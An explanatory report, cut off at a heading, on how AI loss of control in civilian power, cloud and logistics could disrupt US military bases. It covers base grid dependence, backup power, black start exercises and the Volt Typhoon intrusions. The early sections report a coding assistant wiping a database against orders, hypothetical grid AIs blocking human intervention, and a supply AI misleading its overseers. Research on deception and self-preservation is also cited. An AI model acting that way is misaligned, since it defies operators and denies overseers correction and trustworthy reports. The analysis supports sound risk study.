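# Military dependence on civilian power, cloud and logistics as a route for AI loss of control

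## How could a failure of civilian AI reach the armed forces?

Modern armed forces buy much of what they need to operate from civilian companies. Utilities sell them electricity, commercial data centres hold and process their data, shipping lines and railways carry their equipment, and manufacturers maintain the software in their weapons. This saves defence ministries the expense of building their own power stations and merchant fleets, but it also means that a disruption to a civilian company can disrupt the armed forces. For example, a storm that brings down the power lines into a town may also cut the supply to the base outside it.

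AI adds a new way for civilian failures to disrupt armed forces. If people lost control of an AI system that ran a civilian service, the forces relying on that service might lose a capability, or find it being used for the wrong purposes, even if all their own AI systems worked as intended. Here, civilian AI means AI run by or for civilian operators, and military AI means AI run by or for armed forces. The same model can be both, since a developer may sell it to a port and to an army.

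### Losing control of an AI system

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter and requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coding assistant that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers that incident, but the stricter one does not because regaining control was simple. In military documents, the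 term can also mean an adversary seizing a nuclear weapon or merely the loss of some information.

Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, read 130 works to find out what researchers mean by "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their cost. They ranked these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

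- Deviation causes some harm but is easy to stop. The wiped database belongs here, and so does a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a line taken from a US government risk assessment of 2011 and adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 priced scenarios fall here.
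- Strict loss of control is total and permanent, which in practice means human extinction. The other four scenarios fall here.

Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees. A civilian failure that crippled an army for a month and then ended would normally count as bounded. But financial cost is a poor measure of military harm. A power cut at one radar site costs the utility almost nothing, yet it could matter enormously during an attack. The ranking also uses a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so a short catastrophe and a long one with the same cost rank equally. For armed forces with limited reserves, duration may matter more than severity.

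Under these definitions, people can lose control of an AI system even if it does not rebel. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system works around human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions that then become too complex or opaque for them to supervise. Stix and colleagues add that the trigger may be misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend) or a malfunction.

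Several more familiar events could also cut power to the same building. In an ordinary outage, a storm or a worn part stops the service, but operators still control their equipment. In a human cyberattack, a person or state directs the damage, and governments can try to deter, punish or bargain with them. An AI failure counts as an accident as long as operators can notice the error and override or switch off the system.

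*The Missing Boundary* (2026) distinguishes an attempt from a loss of control more formally. Control has failed if an AI agent takes an action its operator has not authorised in the current state of the environment, the action changes something in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. An auditor can check all three conditions against records without guessing at the agent's motives. The test may be too narrow for infrastructure, though. A grid system with broad authority to disconnect customers might cut off a base without taking any unauthorised action, and its operators might still be unable to correct it.

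Telling these causes apart would matter a great deal in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four times with different groups of officials, former officials and analysts. The players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players learned only in the second half that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. They wanted to mobilise against further Chinese moves around Taiwan if China was responsible, but to get China's help quickly in locking down networks if a rogue AI was. They judged that the United States could hardly do both. The designers deliberately withheld the culprit's identity, so the exercise shows how much the response would depend on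 attribution, but not how hard attribution would be in practice.

### From a civilian service to a military function

For a civilian failure of this kind to reach the armed forces, four things have to happen:

1. An AI system has real authority over a civilian service.
2. People lose control of that system.
3. The service stops, or goes astray, for longer than the military buffer lasts.
4. A military function fails or changes, although no military AI has failed.

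If any link is missing, the harm stays civilian or stays small.

Authority here means what the system can do without a person. Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI system's affordances, the ways it can act on the world, from its permissions, the actions its operators have authorised. If software only reads grid sensors and advises a dispatcher, its advice may be bad, but the dispatcher still decides whether to open the breaker. The chain requires software that can send the command itself and has permission to do so.

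People can then lose control of a system without being locked out of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. A utility that no longer employed anyone able to balance the grid by hand could not end a blackout by switching off the AI, because doing so would itself cause one. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases where it is "impossible". Even if the utility could regain control, an army that depends on its power could be harmed if recovery took too long.

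How long a military function can continue after a civilian service stops depends on its buffer of fuel, batteries, spare parts or stored data. Suppose a command post has a generator with three days of fuel, and the public grid fails for ten days. The post would work normally for three days, then have no power for the remaining seven. If its staff switched off everything except the radios and a few computers, and this halved fuel use, the fuel would last six days, leaving four without power. A tanker bringing two days' fuel every second day would cover the whole outage, provided the fuel depot had power for its pumps and the haulier's computers worked. Whether the post can keep running through an outage therefore depends on the fuel in its tank plus any deliveries that can still arrive during the same failure.

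Each day that officials spend arguing over whether they face an emergency also uses up a day of the fuel buffer. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

At the last link in the chain, the military may lose control of its own affairs through a system it never bought and perhaps never heard of. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The commander whose post has lost power has lost control in this sense, whether or not the AI system was targeting command posts.

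One published scenario covers most of this chain. In *Not Just Superintelligence* (2025), quoted by Stix and colleagues, Kalra and Boudreaux imagine AI systems that impose blackouts to balance the grid. Consumers buy batteries, which raises demand, and the systems respond by taking over power generation. Some block human intervention entirely, and they target military bases as "inefficient users". The quoted outline does not include how long the bases could run on their own generators, so it is unclear whether the blackouts would stop any military function.

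That scenario involves disabling a military function, or stopping it. An AI system could also redirect a function, leaving it running but changing what it does or whom it serves. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a defence ministry contracts with a vendor for an AI system to manage its supply chains. The system begins to reroute supplies according to its own threat assessments, and its explanations satisfy its overseers. When a real disruption comes six months later, forward positions are short of supplies. This system is military AI because it works for a defence ministry, but a commercial carrier's scheduling software could misroute military cargo in much the same way.

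Buffers such as generators and reserve stores protect less well against redirected supplies than against an outage. A power failure is obvious and the generator starts, but when supplies go to the wrong place, nothing visibly stops. Nobody opens the reserve stores, and units may run down their stocks without knowing that replacements are not coming. The outcome then depends largely on how soon somebody notices.

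### Where the danger lies

Researchers disagree about where a loss of control would be most dangerous. Some are most concerned about the armed forces, whose systems can kill and often have to act quickly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes this view and warns, among other risks, that human authority inside military systems could gradually decline without anyone detecting it in time. Others are most concerned about civilian infrastructure. Somani and colleagues warn of failures that spread across essential services. Stix and colleagues list both as high-stakes settings, but they give only two concrete scenarios for each, which is too few to rank them.

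Civilian and military AI also overlap. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that military systems increasingly rely on publicly available models and cloud computing. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) addresses the reverse risk, that military AI could harm civilian services. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that militaries and companies could each grow so dependent on automation that humans no longer have meaningful control. The dispute is over whether to treat civilian and military AI as alternative sources of the worst failure, or whether a failure of civilian AI could bring down what military AI was supposed to protect.

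### What storms and hackers can show about AI

Most of the evidence on this question comes from storms, hackers, software faults and human decisions, such as a supplier's refusal to provide a service, rather than from AI. Most of the public record is American. Cost estimates for AI scenarios also rely on data unrelated to AI. For a scenario in which a security AI paralyses hospitals and ports, Stix and colleagues estimated what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have cost had they struck the whole United States, and got a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. For the grid scenario, they assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union went unmet for three months. They multiplied the shortfall by a Texas estimate of the cost of an undelivered megawatt-hour and got about $2.26 trillion.

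Evidence from incidents that AI did not cause is useful for the later steps in this chain. A generator burns fuel at the same rate whatever caused the blackout, so a hurricane can show how long a base can run on backup power. An intrusion by human hackers can show that it is possible to get from a utility's office network to its breakers, and a dispute with a supplier can show whether an army has an alternative.

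Such cases provide almost no evidence about the earlier links, and even a long record of storms couldn't show how often an AI system would escape its operators. Research on AI fills only part of the gap. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of traits that could help an AI system resist control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. The evidence is weak mainly because the test conditions were artificial, and responsible laboratories may be unable to run realistic tests of the most dangerous traits. The studies also cover models only up to mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. They leave out passive loss of control, which a utility or shipping line might slide into.

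An outage caused by AI could be longer or shorter than past outages. Storms pass and faulty updates don't adapt to repairs, while state hackers may hold back for fear of retaliation. An AI system out of control might undo each repair, or fail in many places at once because many operators had bought the same model. The record of past outages would then make buffers look safer than they are. But a misdirected control system may leave equipment intact, whereas a hurricane snaps poles and floods substations. If crews could disconnect the software and still knew how to work the breakers by hand, they might restore power before the command post had used its first day of fuel.

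## How far do military bases depend on the commercial grid, and how long can they run without it?

American military bases buy nearly all their electricity from civilian utilities. The Department of Defense plans for the bases' most important work to continue for 14 days without that supply, but the drills that test this usually last less than a day.

### How much power comes from outside

Conger's *Managing Disaster at the US Department of Defense* reports that Dale Marks, the assistant secretary responsible for energy and bases, told a House subcommittee on 4 March 2026 that 98 per cent of the department's electricity comes from off-base sources. A 2014 study put the civilian grid's share at 99 per cent, according to a summary in Air University's *Critical Infrastructure Risk and Resource Allocation*. The difference is too small to mean much, since the figures may rest on different methods.

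The 98 per cent figure doesn't show what would stop if the grid failed, because some of the electricity lights houses and shops, and many important buildings have generators. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed the 34 assets that the Pentagon considered most critical. All of them needed electricity continuously, and 31 relied mainly on commercial grids. The year before, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had warned that those grids were increasingly fragile. *Electricity demand is rising* (Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian, 2026) describes the 34 as installations, but GAO counted assets, and an asset may be a single facility on a much larger base.

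The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in a four-year study, *Department of Defense Dependencies on Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which makes recommendations on fuel, communications, transport and water as well as electricity. According to The Washington Times (2025), the task force warned that attacks on such services could cause "potentially severe" delays in sending forces abroad.

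Power cuts at home matter more to fighting abroad than they once did. In the world wars, the American grid supported the fighting mainly by powering arms factories. Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson (2026) point out in *Powering the Fight* that units at domestic bases now carry out cyber operations, support special forces with drones and process intelligence from overseas while an operation is under way. Newer equipment also needs more electricity. Marine Corps officials have said that a hangar for the F-35 fighter uses two and a half times as much as one for the older Hornet and Harrier.

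Even so, the Pentagon uses only about 1 per cent of the nation's electricity, although Dockery and colleagues describe it as the country's largest consumer. Critical missions account for only part of that 1 per cent, so keeping them supplied during a national shortage would take little from everyone else. It is harder to get power to a particular base when the lines leading to it are down.

Civilian companies also run some of the electrical systems inside bases. Since 1997, Congress has let the Pentagon transfer a base's electrical system to a utility. The Atlantic Council's *Dissolving the fence* (2025) lists 369 Army, 174 Air Force and 58 Navy utility systems that have been privatized, and calls for more. It argues that utilities earn a return on what they invest, whereas base commanders divert maintenance money to more urgent needs and run equipment until it breaks. Private ownership may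 well improve maintenance, but it could also allow a fault in a company's control software to spread from the line outside the base to the network inside.

Public figures on how often bases lose power are old and hard to compare. The newest are for fiscal year 2021, when installations across the United States had more than 6,000 outages totaling more than 3,000 days, or about 12 hours per outage, according to a trade-press report cited in *Dissolving the fence*. For fiscal 2013, GAO cites a Pentagon count of 180 disruptions, costing an average of about $220,000 a day. That count left out disruptions shorter than eight hours, which explains at least part of the apparent 33-fold increase.

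The Pentagon still sends Congress an annual energy report, but the Department of Defense's *Installation Energy* page, which describes the report, gives no outage counts. According to Conger, the department began tracking the effects of extreme weather, including storm damage, across all its bases only in 2024, and congressional auditors found in February 2026 that the system was still incomplete.

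### Texas in 2021 and Guam in 2023

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri left Texas short of electricity, and grid operators imposed rolling blackouts. Twelve of the state's 15 military installations lost power for several days, according to Dockery and colleagues.

The harm to military work extended beyond the bases. The Association of Defense Communities (2024) found that military families, defence manufacturers, and water and gas utilities had also lost power. About 70 per cent of American service members and their families live off base, so a generator may keep an operations room running while its staff are at home without heat or water.

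Some of the problems began on the bases themselves. Lieutenant General Douglas Gabram of the Army's Installation Management Command told Congress that the Army's ageing facilities and systems had failed first and suffered the most damage. Reconnecting the bases to the grid would not have repaired that damage.

Guam is a centre of American operations in the western Pacific, and Senator Dan Sullivan complained at a June 2025 hearing that the United States had concentrated too many forces in places like it (transcript in Senate Armed Services Committee, *Update on Matters Within the Jurisdiction of the Assistant Secretaries*, 2026). Typhoon Mawar struck the island on 24 May 2023 and cut off 98 per cent of its electricity customers. A week later the local utility had restored power to only about a quarter of the island, and Naval Base Guam expected to wait several weeks. Andersen Air Force Base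 still carried out resupply and evacuation missions, using its own generators and fuel reserves.

At Andersen, the civilian service stopped, but the buffer lasted, so the military function continued. It is harder to draw a conclusion from Texas, because the figure of 12 bases counts those that lost power and doesn't show which missions, if any, had to stop.

Uri's outage of several days was well within the Pentagon's 14-day plan, although Emanuel and colleagues list it among the storms that exceeded the Pentagon's planning assumptions. The naval base on Guam and Hurricane Ida are better examples. Outages after Ida lasted longer than the Pentagon plans for, according to the Association of Defense Communities.

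### Why utilities need not reconnect bases first

A utility has to choose which lines to repair first after a storm and which customers to cut off in a shortage. Apart from federal emergency orders, Dockery and colleagues found no federal statute, regulatory rule or state utility code that requires a utility to favour a military base over an ordinary home or shop. *Wired for Defense* (2024), by SAFE, an American group that campaigns for more transmission lines, reports that no federal rule requires grid planners to give bases special consideration either.

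The gap arises because US states oversee the utilities that deliver power locally, while defence is a federal matter. For *The Hidden Security Challenge*, Santos (2026) interviewed 26 people in defence, energy and government, with Michigan as her main case. She concluded that nobody has clear authority to make sure that bases get the power their missions need. State officials tend to treat a base as one more large customer. Bases contribute to the problem by keeping quiet about shortages and weaknesses, for fear of exposing them to an enemy, so state officials don't know what to plan for.

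Dominion Energy, which supplies Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia, puts hospitals, fire and police stations and water treatment plants ahead of ordinary customers when restoring power. Its restoration order does not mention defence facilities.

A base without a legal claim may still get its power back early. After Hurricane Idalia in 2023, utilities quickly restored supplies to bases in Florida and Georgia. Santos found that bases get attention mostly through personal relationships, and the national association of state utility regulators has tried to build these by bringing Eglin Air Force Base in Florida together with its gas and electricity suppliers. These relationships work as long as people at the utility make the decisions and know whom to call. If software set the order of repairs, it would follow whatever priorities somebody had entered, which might not include a base that had relied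 on phone calls.

California is an exception. Since a 1980 decision by the state's Public Utilities Commission, utilities there have exempted government agencies essential to national defence from rotating outages, as they do hospitals and fire stations. The exemption covers deliberate cuts during a shortage but not the order of repairs after a storm. A similar rule could have helped the bases in Texas, where operators were choosing whom to disconnect, but it would not have helped Guam, where a typhoon had knocked out the network.

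Congress came closest to a national scheme in 2015, when it created a category called defense critical electric infrastructure. It covers electrical equipment that serves a critical defence facility but belongs to someone else, such as the substation that feeds a command centre. The Department of Energy and the Pentagon chose the critical facilities in 2019, and the department notified the utilities that supply them.

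The designation therefore lets a utility know that one of its customers matters to national defence. It also keeps information about the most important lines and substations from public disclosure, but it does not oblige the utility to restore those lines first. The two departments agreed in September 2020 to work together on protecting this equipment, and an advisory committee made recommendations in 2022. Dockery and colleagues and Emanuel and colleagues both report that the partnership has not yet been put into practice and that many of the recommendations have not been carried out.

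Those two verdicts are not independent. Wilson Rickerson, who heads the consultancy Converge Strategies, co-wrote both papers and was an editor of Santos's brief. Dockery manages the Navy account at Schneider Electric Federal. The legal position is easy to check, but the judgement that officials have badly neglected the problem comes largely from people who work on solving it.

Competition for power could make it more important which customers power companies supply first. Emanuel and colleagues cite a forecast that AI data centres, chip factories and similar industries will raise electricity demand by as much as 25 per cent by 2030. They worry that large commercial customers will pay a premium, giving power companies a financial reason to serve them before the armed forces.

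### What 99.9 per cent availability means

Congress has told the Pentagon to keep its critical missions powered, but it has not told utilities to give bases priority. It set the target in January 2021, when it added *Energy resilience and energy security measures on military installations* to the U.S. Code. By the end of fiscal 2030, all the energy each base needs for its critical missions must be available at least 99.9 per cent of the time in every fiscal year. Critical missions can include headquarters, airfields, missile fields and radars, but not housing or shops.

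Availability is the time with power divided by the total time:

availability = uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime)

A mission that must have power for 99.9 per cent of the year can be without it for 8.76 hours. The Department of Defense's *Metrics and Standards for Energy Resilience at Military Installations* (2021) sets stricter levels for some missions and also applies each percentage to a 14-day (336-hour) disruption.

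| Required availability | Critical missions | Downtime allowed in a year | Downtime allowed in a 14-day disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | All, as a minimum | 8 hours 46 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 99.999% | Operational headquarters, airfields, naval harbours, munitions plants and stores, most radars, space launch, communications | 5 minutes 15 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 99.9999% | Missile fields, missile-warning radars, satellite control, cyber operations, biological defence | 32 seconds | 1 second |

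The annual percentage is a poor guide to how a base would cope with a long outage. If a mission's grid supply is available 99.9 per cent of the year, the remaining 8.76 hours could be lost in a single cut or in 105 cuts of five minutes each. A computer room with ten minutes of battery power and no generator would keep running through the short cuts, provided the batteries could recharge in between, but would fail in the long one.

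A two-week outage with no backup power would use 38 times the annual downtime allowance. The mission's availability for that year would still be 96.2 per cent, which sounds close to the target. In a year without serious outages, the mission might score nearly 100 per cent even if its generator had never worked, because the score would reflect the reliability of the civilian grid.

The percentages are much harder to meet when applied to a 14-day disruption, because the outage allowed under the minimum standard falls from almost nine hours to 20 minutes. A missile field could lose power for only about a second, so it would need batteries or another source that takes over almost instantly. But the standards let each military department choose a different period. According to Emanuel and colleagues, the Army and Navy are aiming for up to 14 days of backup power and the Air Force for up to seven,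 and most bases have not yet reached their goals.

*Dissolving the fence* reports that average system reliability in 2024 was about 0.4 percentage points below the target. That suggests availability of around 99.5 per cent, or 44 hours without power in a year, five times the allowance. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 standards apply to the supply reaching critical missions, not to a base's whole electrical system. They also define downtime as the time a mission can tolerate without power before it fails, not the time the power was actually off. A base with a poor system average might still keep its few critical buildings running.

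Congress may get a more direct answer in about a year. If the defence secretary determines by the end of fiscal 2027 that the department will miss the 2030 target, he must report the expected shortfall and the reasons for it within 90 days, by late December 2027.

### Batteries, generators and fuel

Much of the public evidence about backup power comes from black start exercises, in which organisers cut off a base's outside energy before anyone turns on its generators, then check whether the backup starts by itself, takes over the load and keeps carrying it. According to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began the programme in 2018 and had run exercises at 33 installations by September 2025. These included Fort Bragg in North Carolina, which nearly 150,000 people use each day, and sites in England and Japan.

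The researchers visit the base several times before an exercise to study the buildings, find out which missions need power and plan for safety. Most people on the base get little warning. Some exercises add another problem, such as a cyberattack on control systems or a rocket launch during the outage. Afterwards the researchers give the base a report of what happened in each building and when. The U.S. Army's *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* recounts how the exercises began as a research project and became a legal requirement. Each of the three military departments must hold at least five a year, a requirement that now runs through fiscal 2032.

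Electronic equipment needs batteries in the first seconds of an outage because generators take time to start. Without them, it shuts down abruptly. In some exercises, batteries failed or ran down unexpectedly because they were old or the generators had trouble. Christopher Lashway, one of the researchers, described a large communications room going offline, after which phones and computers stopped working.

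The generators then have to start and take over. *JB McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst Pulls the Plug* (Stapleton, 2020) reports that some buildings' generators started at the New Jersey base in November 2020, while others did not. During the Lincoln Laboratory exercises, some generators failed because nobody had serviced them regularly or refuelled them during the outage. In other cases, staff had wrongly assumed that a generator supplied their whole building.

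Even a working generator with a full tank may not keep a base running. Emergency circuits often leave out air conditioning, and without it a room full of computers quickly gets so hot that the machines shut down. In one case, a drop in pressure coincided with a switch resetting and set off a hangar's fire-suppression system, covering the hangar in foam. Checking each piece of equipment separately would probably not have revealed that risk.

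Keeping a generator running for two weeks is harder than starting it. A study cited by Emanuel and colleagues found that a single, well-maintained emergency generator cannot guarantee power through an outage of several days. A second one helps, but only if the two fail for unrelated reasons. If they do, and each has a 90 per cent chance of running for 14 days, the chance that at least one lasts is 99 per cent. If both draw on the same tank, they will both stop when the fuel runs out.

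Fuel is therefore the weak point in a long outage. According to Emanuel and colleagues, the Pentagon assumes in its planning that bases can keep refuelling their diesel generators for weeks without mechanical trouble. The 2021 standards call for bases to have fuelling plans and contracts, and warn that even the best equipment is of limited use unless the fuel supply is secure against physical and cyber threats. But fuel suppliers may be unable to fulfil those contracts if the same blackout affects them.

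The U.S. Code's *Energy policy of the Department of Defense* sets a much more ambitious aim. It requires the military departments to consider, where feasible, energy projects that need fuel from outside the base no more than once every two years, which is about 52 times as long as the 14-day plan. Such a reserve would also protect against repeated outages. Emanuel and colleagues note that Ukrainian officials have reported more than 1,000 attacks on their country's grid since February 2022. A base that used half of a two-week stock in one blackout would have only a week's fuel for the next if no delivery arrived in between.

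### How much the exercises prove

Some exercises have gone well. The EIS Council's *Why the World's Leading Organizations Run Black Start Exercises* cites Fort Buchanan in Puerto Rico, where a health clinic, a commissary and a welcome centre stayed open through a simulated eight-hour blackout in May 2025. The generators evidently worked. But the U.S. Code expressly excludes commissaries, which are grocery shops, from its definition of a critical mission, so the result is weaker evidence of military readiness than it may appear.

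Most of the exercises are also too short to test a two-week plan. Those run by Lincoln Laboratory lasted up to 15 hours. The U.S. Army's *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start* gives eight hours as the time a base must show it can work without power. The Air Force's longest exercise up to that point, at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, lasted 24 hours, according to the Air Force Civil Engineer Center. The law would allow a five-day exercise. Missed fuel deliveries, worn parts and tired staff might not cause trouble until long after the first day.

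Conditions in these exercises are often easier than they would be in a real emergency. Planning visits let engineers fix faults before the power goes off. *Fort McCoy holds Black Start exercise*, published by the Pentagon's media service, DVIDS, reports that little training was under way at the Wisconsin base during its exercise, which probably made the outage easier to manage. Usually only the base loses power, so fuel depots in the nearby town can still pump diesel and staff still have heating and water at home, neither of which would be true in a regional blackout.

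The people who run the exercises also have a reason to emphasize faults. David Spence, who led the exercise at Fort Stewart in Georgia, said it was meant to find gaps and help make the case for money to close them. He stressed that it was not a pass-or-fail test. The published accounts therefore show how backup power can fail, but they do not give failure rates.

Santos's interviews suggest that problems may go unnoticed between exercises. Bases often assume their backup power is adequate and seldom check it. Each has an energy manager, but that person often has other jobs, and civilian managers have limited authority to make decisions for the whole base. Robert McMahon, a former assistant secretary of defence, told Congress that the main lesson of the early exercises was how poorly senior leaders, himself included, had understood what would happen when the power went off.

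The Pentagon's standards allow another site to take over a base's mission if the base can no longer carry it out, as long as that site meets the same power requirements. This protects well against a local storm, but less well against a fault in software that both sites' utilities use.

### Microgrids and small reactors

A microgrid is a local power system that can disconnect from the public grid and keep supplying selected buildings. Unlike separate generators, its power sources are connected, so if one fails, the others can take up its load. Operators can also switch off less important buildings to make the fuel last longer.

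During a heatwave in August 2020, the local utility asked Marine Corps Air Station Miramar, near San Diego, to power parts of itself from its microgrid. Dockery and colleagues report that this freed enough electricity for about 2,000 homes, and that the base now receives credits from the utility when it reduces demand in this way. But the grid was still operating and the microgrid met only part of the base's demand, so the episode does not show that Miramar could run alone for two weeks.

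Microgrids are expensive, though their cost varies greatly with the size of the base and what is already there. The Department of Defense's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* (2023), a budget request for fiscal 2024, lists 18 construction projects, including another energy project at Miramar. Together they cost $548 million, an average of about $30 million each. The total includes $5.65 million for emergency backup power at one air base in South Korea.

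Most microgrids also need something from outside. For Anniston Army Depot in Alabama, the Department of Defense's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* describes a system that should keep critical loads running for at least 14 days. Two Army-owned natural gas plants and the utility's solar panels will supply its power. Because the Army owns the gas plants, it won't depend on the power company's generators, but it will still need gas from outside suppliers. Gas suppliers were among the utilities that had outages during Winter Storm Uri.

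The controls could also cause problems. Jean Sack, who leads the Lincoln Laboratory exercises, says microgrids are highly customised and complicated to operate, and her team hopes to design a standard version. Standard equipment would be easier to maintain and to train people on, but if many bases used the same control software, one flaw could affect all of them.

The Army hopes nuclear power will remove the need for frequent fuel deliveries. Under Executive Order 14299, its Janus Program must have a microreactor (a very small nuclear power station) running on a domestic base by 30 September 2028. By August 2026 the Army had named nine candidate sites, including Fort Bragg, Fort Campbell and Redstone Arsenal. It plans to connect each reactor to its base by a private wire that bypasses the commercial grid, but the reactors must also be able to run while connected to the grid. The Defense Innovation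 Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has been working on a separate microreactor programme since 2024.

A reactor that could run for years on one load of fuel would come much closer than diesel to the two-year aim in federal law, but it would not make a base self-sufficient. The Army would still need specialised companies to supply fuel and parts, and probably to help with repairs, and it would have fewer of them to choose from than it has diesel suppliers. The base would also need another source of power whenever the reactor shut down for maintenance.

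Dockery and colleagues estimate that installing sophisticated generation at every base would take decades and cost tens of billions of dollars, though they do not give a cost for Janus. The Pentagon requested $723 million for its main energy resilience programme in fiscal 2026, as part of more than $1.5 billion for energy at its installations. At $723 million a year, even $20 billion of work would take about 28 years.

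## What did the Volt Typhoon intrusions show about reaching forces through their utilities?

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state, chose its targets, unlike the storms that cut power to bases in Texas and Guam. It has spent years breaking into American power, water, transport and communications companies. US agencies believe it wants to be able to disrupt these companies in a war. No one has reported that it has used its access to cause an outage.

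### The disclosures of 2023 and 2024

On 24 May, Microsoft (2023) revealed that Volt Typhoon had broken into organisations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States, including utilities, transport and shipping firms, and manufacturers. Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the hackers were developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. It also expected them to spy, the group's usual activity.

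The US government went further in February 2024 with *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partner agencies in four allied countries. The warning drew on investigations inside the victims' networks. The American agencies had "high confidence" that the hackers were pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access in peacetime to disrupt a network in a later crisis. The hackers had kept a foothold in some networks for at least five years, which puts the earliest break-ins around 2019, two years before Microsoft had said the group became active.

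Microsoft had warned about communications links. The agencies were more confident than Microsoft, and they believed the hackers meant to interfere with physical services in several industries. Some victims were small organisations with weak cybersecurity that provided essential services to larger organisations or important places.

### From office computers to breakers

The hackers were hard to spot because they behaved much like employees. They signed in with stolen passwords for real accounts and used administrative software already on the victims' computers, a practice known as living off the land. They also sent their traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices, which made the connections look ordinary. Because they rarely installed malicious software, security programs had little to detect. To catch them, a utility had to notice a valid account doing something unusual.

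Many companies would miss an intrusion like Volt Typhoon's. Dragos, an American firm that protects industrial equipment from hackers, reports in *Launched: 9th Annual Dragos OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* that 56 per cent of its test break-ins used similar methods without setting off an alarm.

An intruder in a utility's office network can read email and steal customer records. To cause a blackout, the intruder normally also has to reach the operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as breakers and pumps. Utilities are supposed to keep the two networks well separated. The security company Dragos found poor separation in 81 per cent of its assessments, but its customers are not a random sample of the industry, and it sells fixes for the problem.

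CISA confirmed one case in which the hackers had moved into a control system and could have entered another. At a water company, they spent nine months working their way to a server next to the control equipment. From there they may have been able to reach treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. These cases are strong evidence that outsiders can get from a utility's office network to the servers next to its control equipment, and occasionally into the control systems themselves.

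### The Guam Power Authority

Guam shows why a foreign planner might want that kind of access. In the presentation *Territorial Climate and Infrastructure Workshop*, Cruz, a manager at the Guam Power Authority, describes the utility as the only power supplier for the island, including the American bases. The US Navy uses about a fifth of the island's energy, according to the utility's *GPA Cybersecurity*.

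Cruz puts the utility's fiscal 2021 sales at 1.6 million megawatt-hours. A fifth of that averages about 37 megawatts, roughly twice the capacity of the Navy's 18-megawatt backup plant at Orote Point. The Navy has other generators and could switch off a good deal in an emergency, but that plant alone could not sustain normal operations.

The Atlantic Council's *US military readiness in the Pacific requires strengthening Guam’s power grid* warns that a power cut on Guam could delay the fuelling and maintenance of ships and aircraft and the unloading of military cargo, and could interfere with radar and communications. Five nuclear-powered attack submarines are based on the island, and submarines load Tomahawk missiles there.

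In 2022, before Volt Typhoon was publicly known, federal agents began visiting Melvyn Kwek, who ran the Guam utility's cybersecurity. They asked him to check his network, then asked to examine it themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *The US’s Worst Fears of Chinese Hacking Are on Display in Guam* (2025). Accounts based on Bloomberg's reporting differ on what the investigators found. Security Boulevard's *China’s Salt Typhoon Attacks Guam entity; US Sanctions Chinese Company* (2025) mentions only unusual activity, while Anvilogic's *Guam’s Strategic Role Makes It a Prime Target* (2025) states that hackers had infiltrated the utility. Neither reports that hackers reached the controls of a power station. The utility describes federal audits and constant monitoring on its website but neither confirms nor denies an intrusion.

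Mistrust made Guam harder to defend. Federal agencies installed monitoring systems on the island's energy, port and telecoms networks, but the utility turned down monitoring by Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, because it was uneasy about outside oversight. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. uncovers hacking campaign targeting Guam's critical infrastructure* adds that rival telecoms companies did not want to publicise their weaknesses. Santos found in her interviews that bases are secretive about their weaknesses too. A utility and a base may therefore each know little about what the other would lose in an attack.

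### Why officials thought the aim was to slow mobilisation

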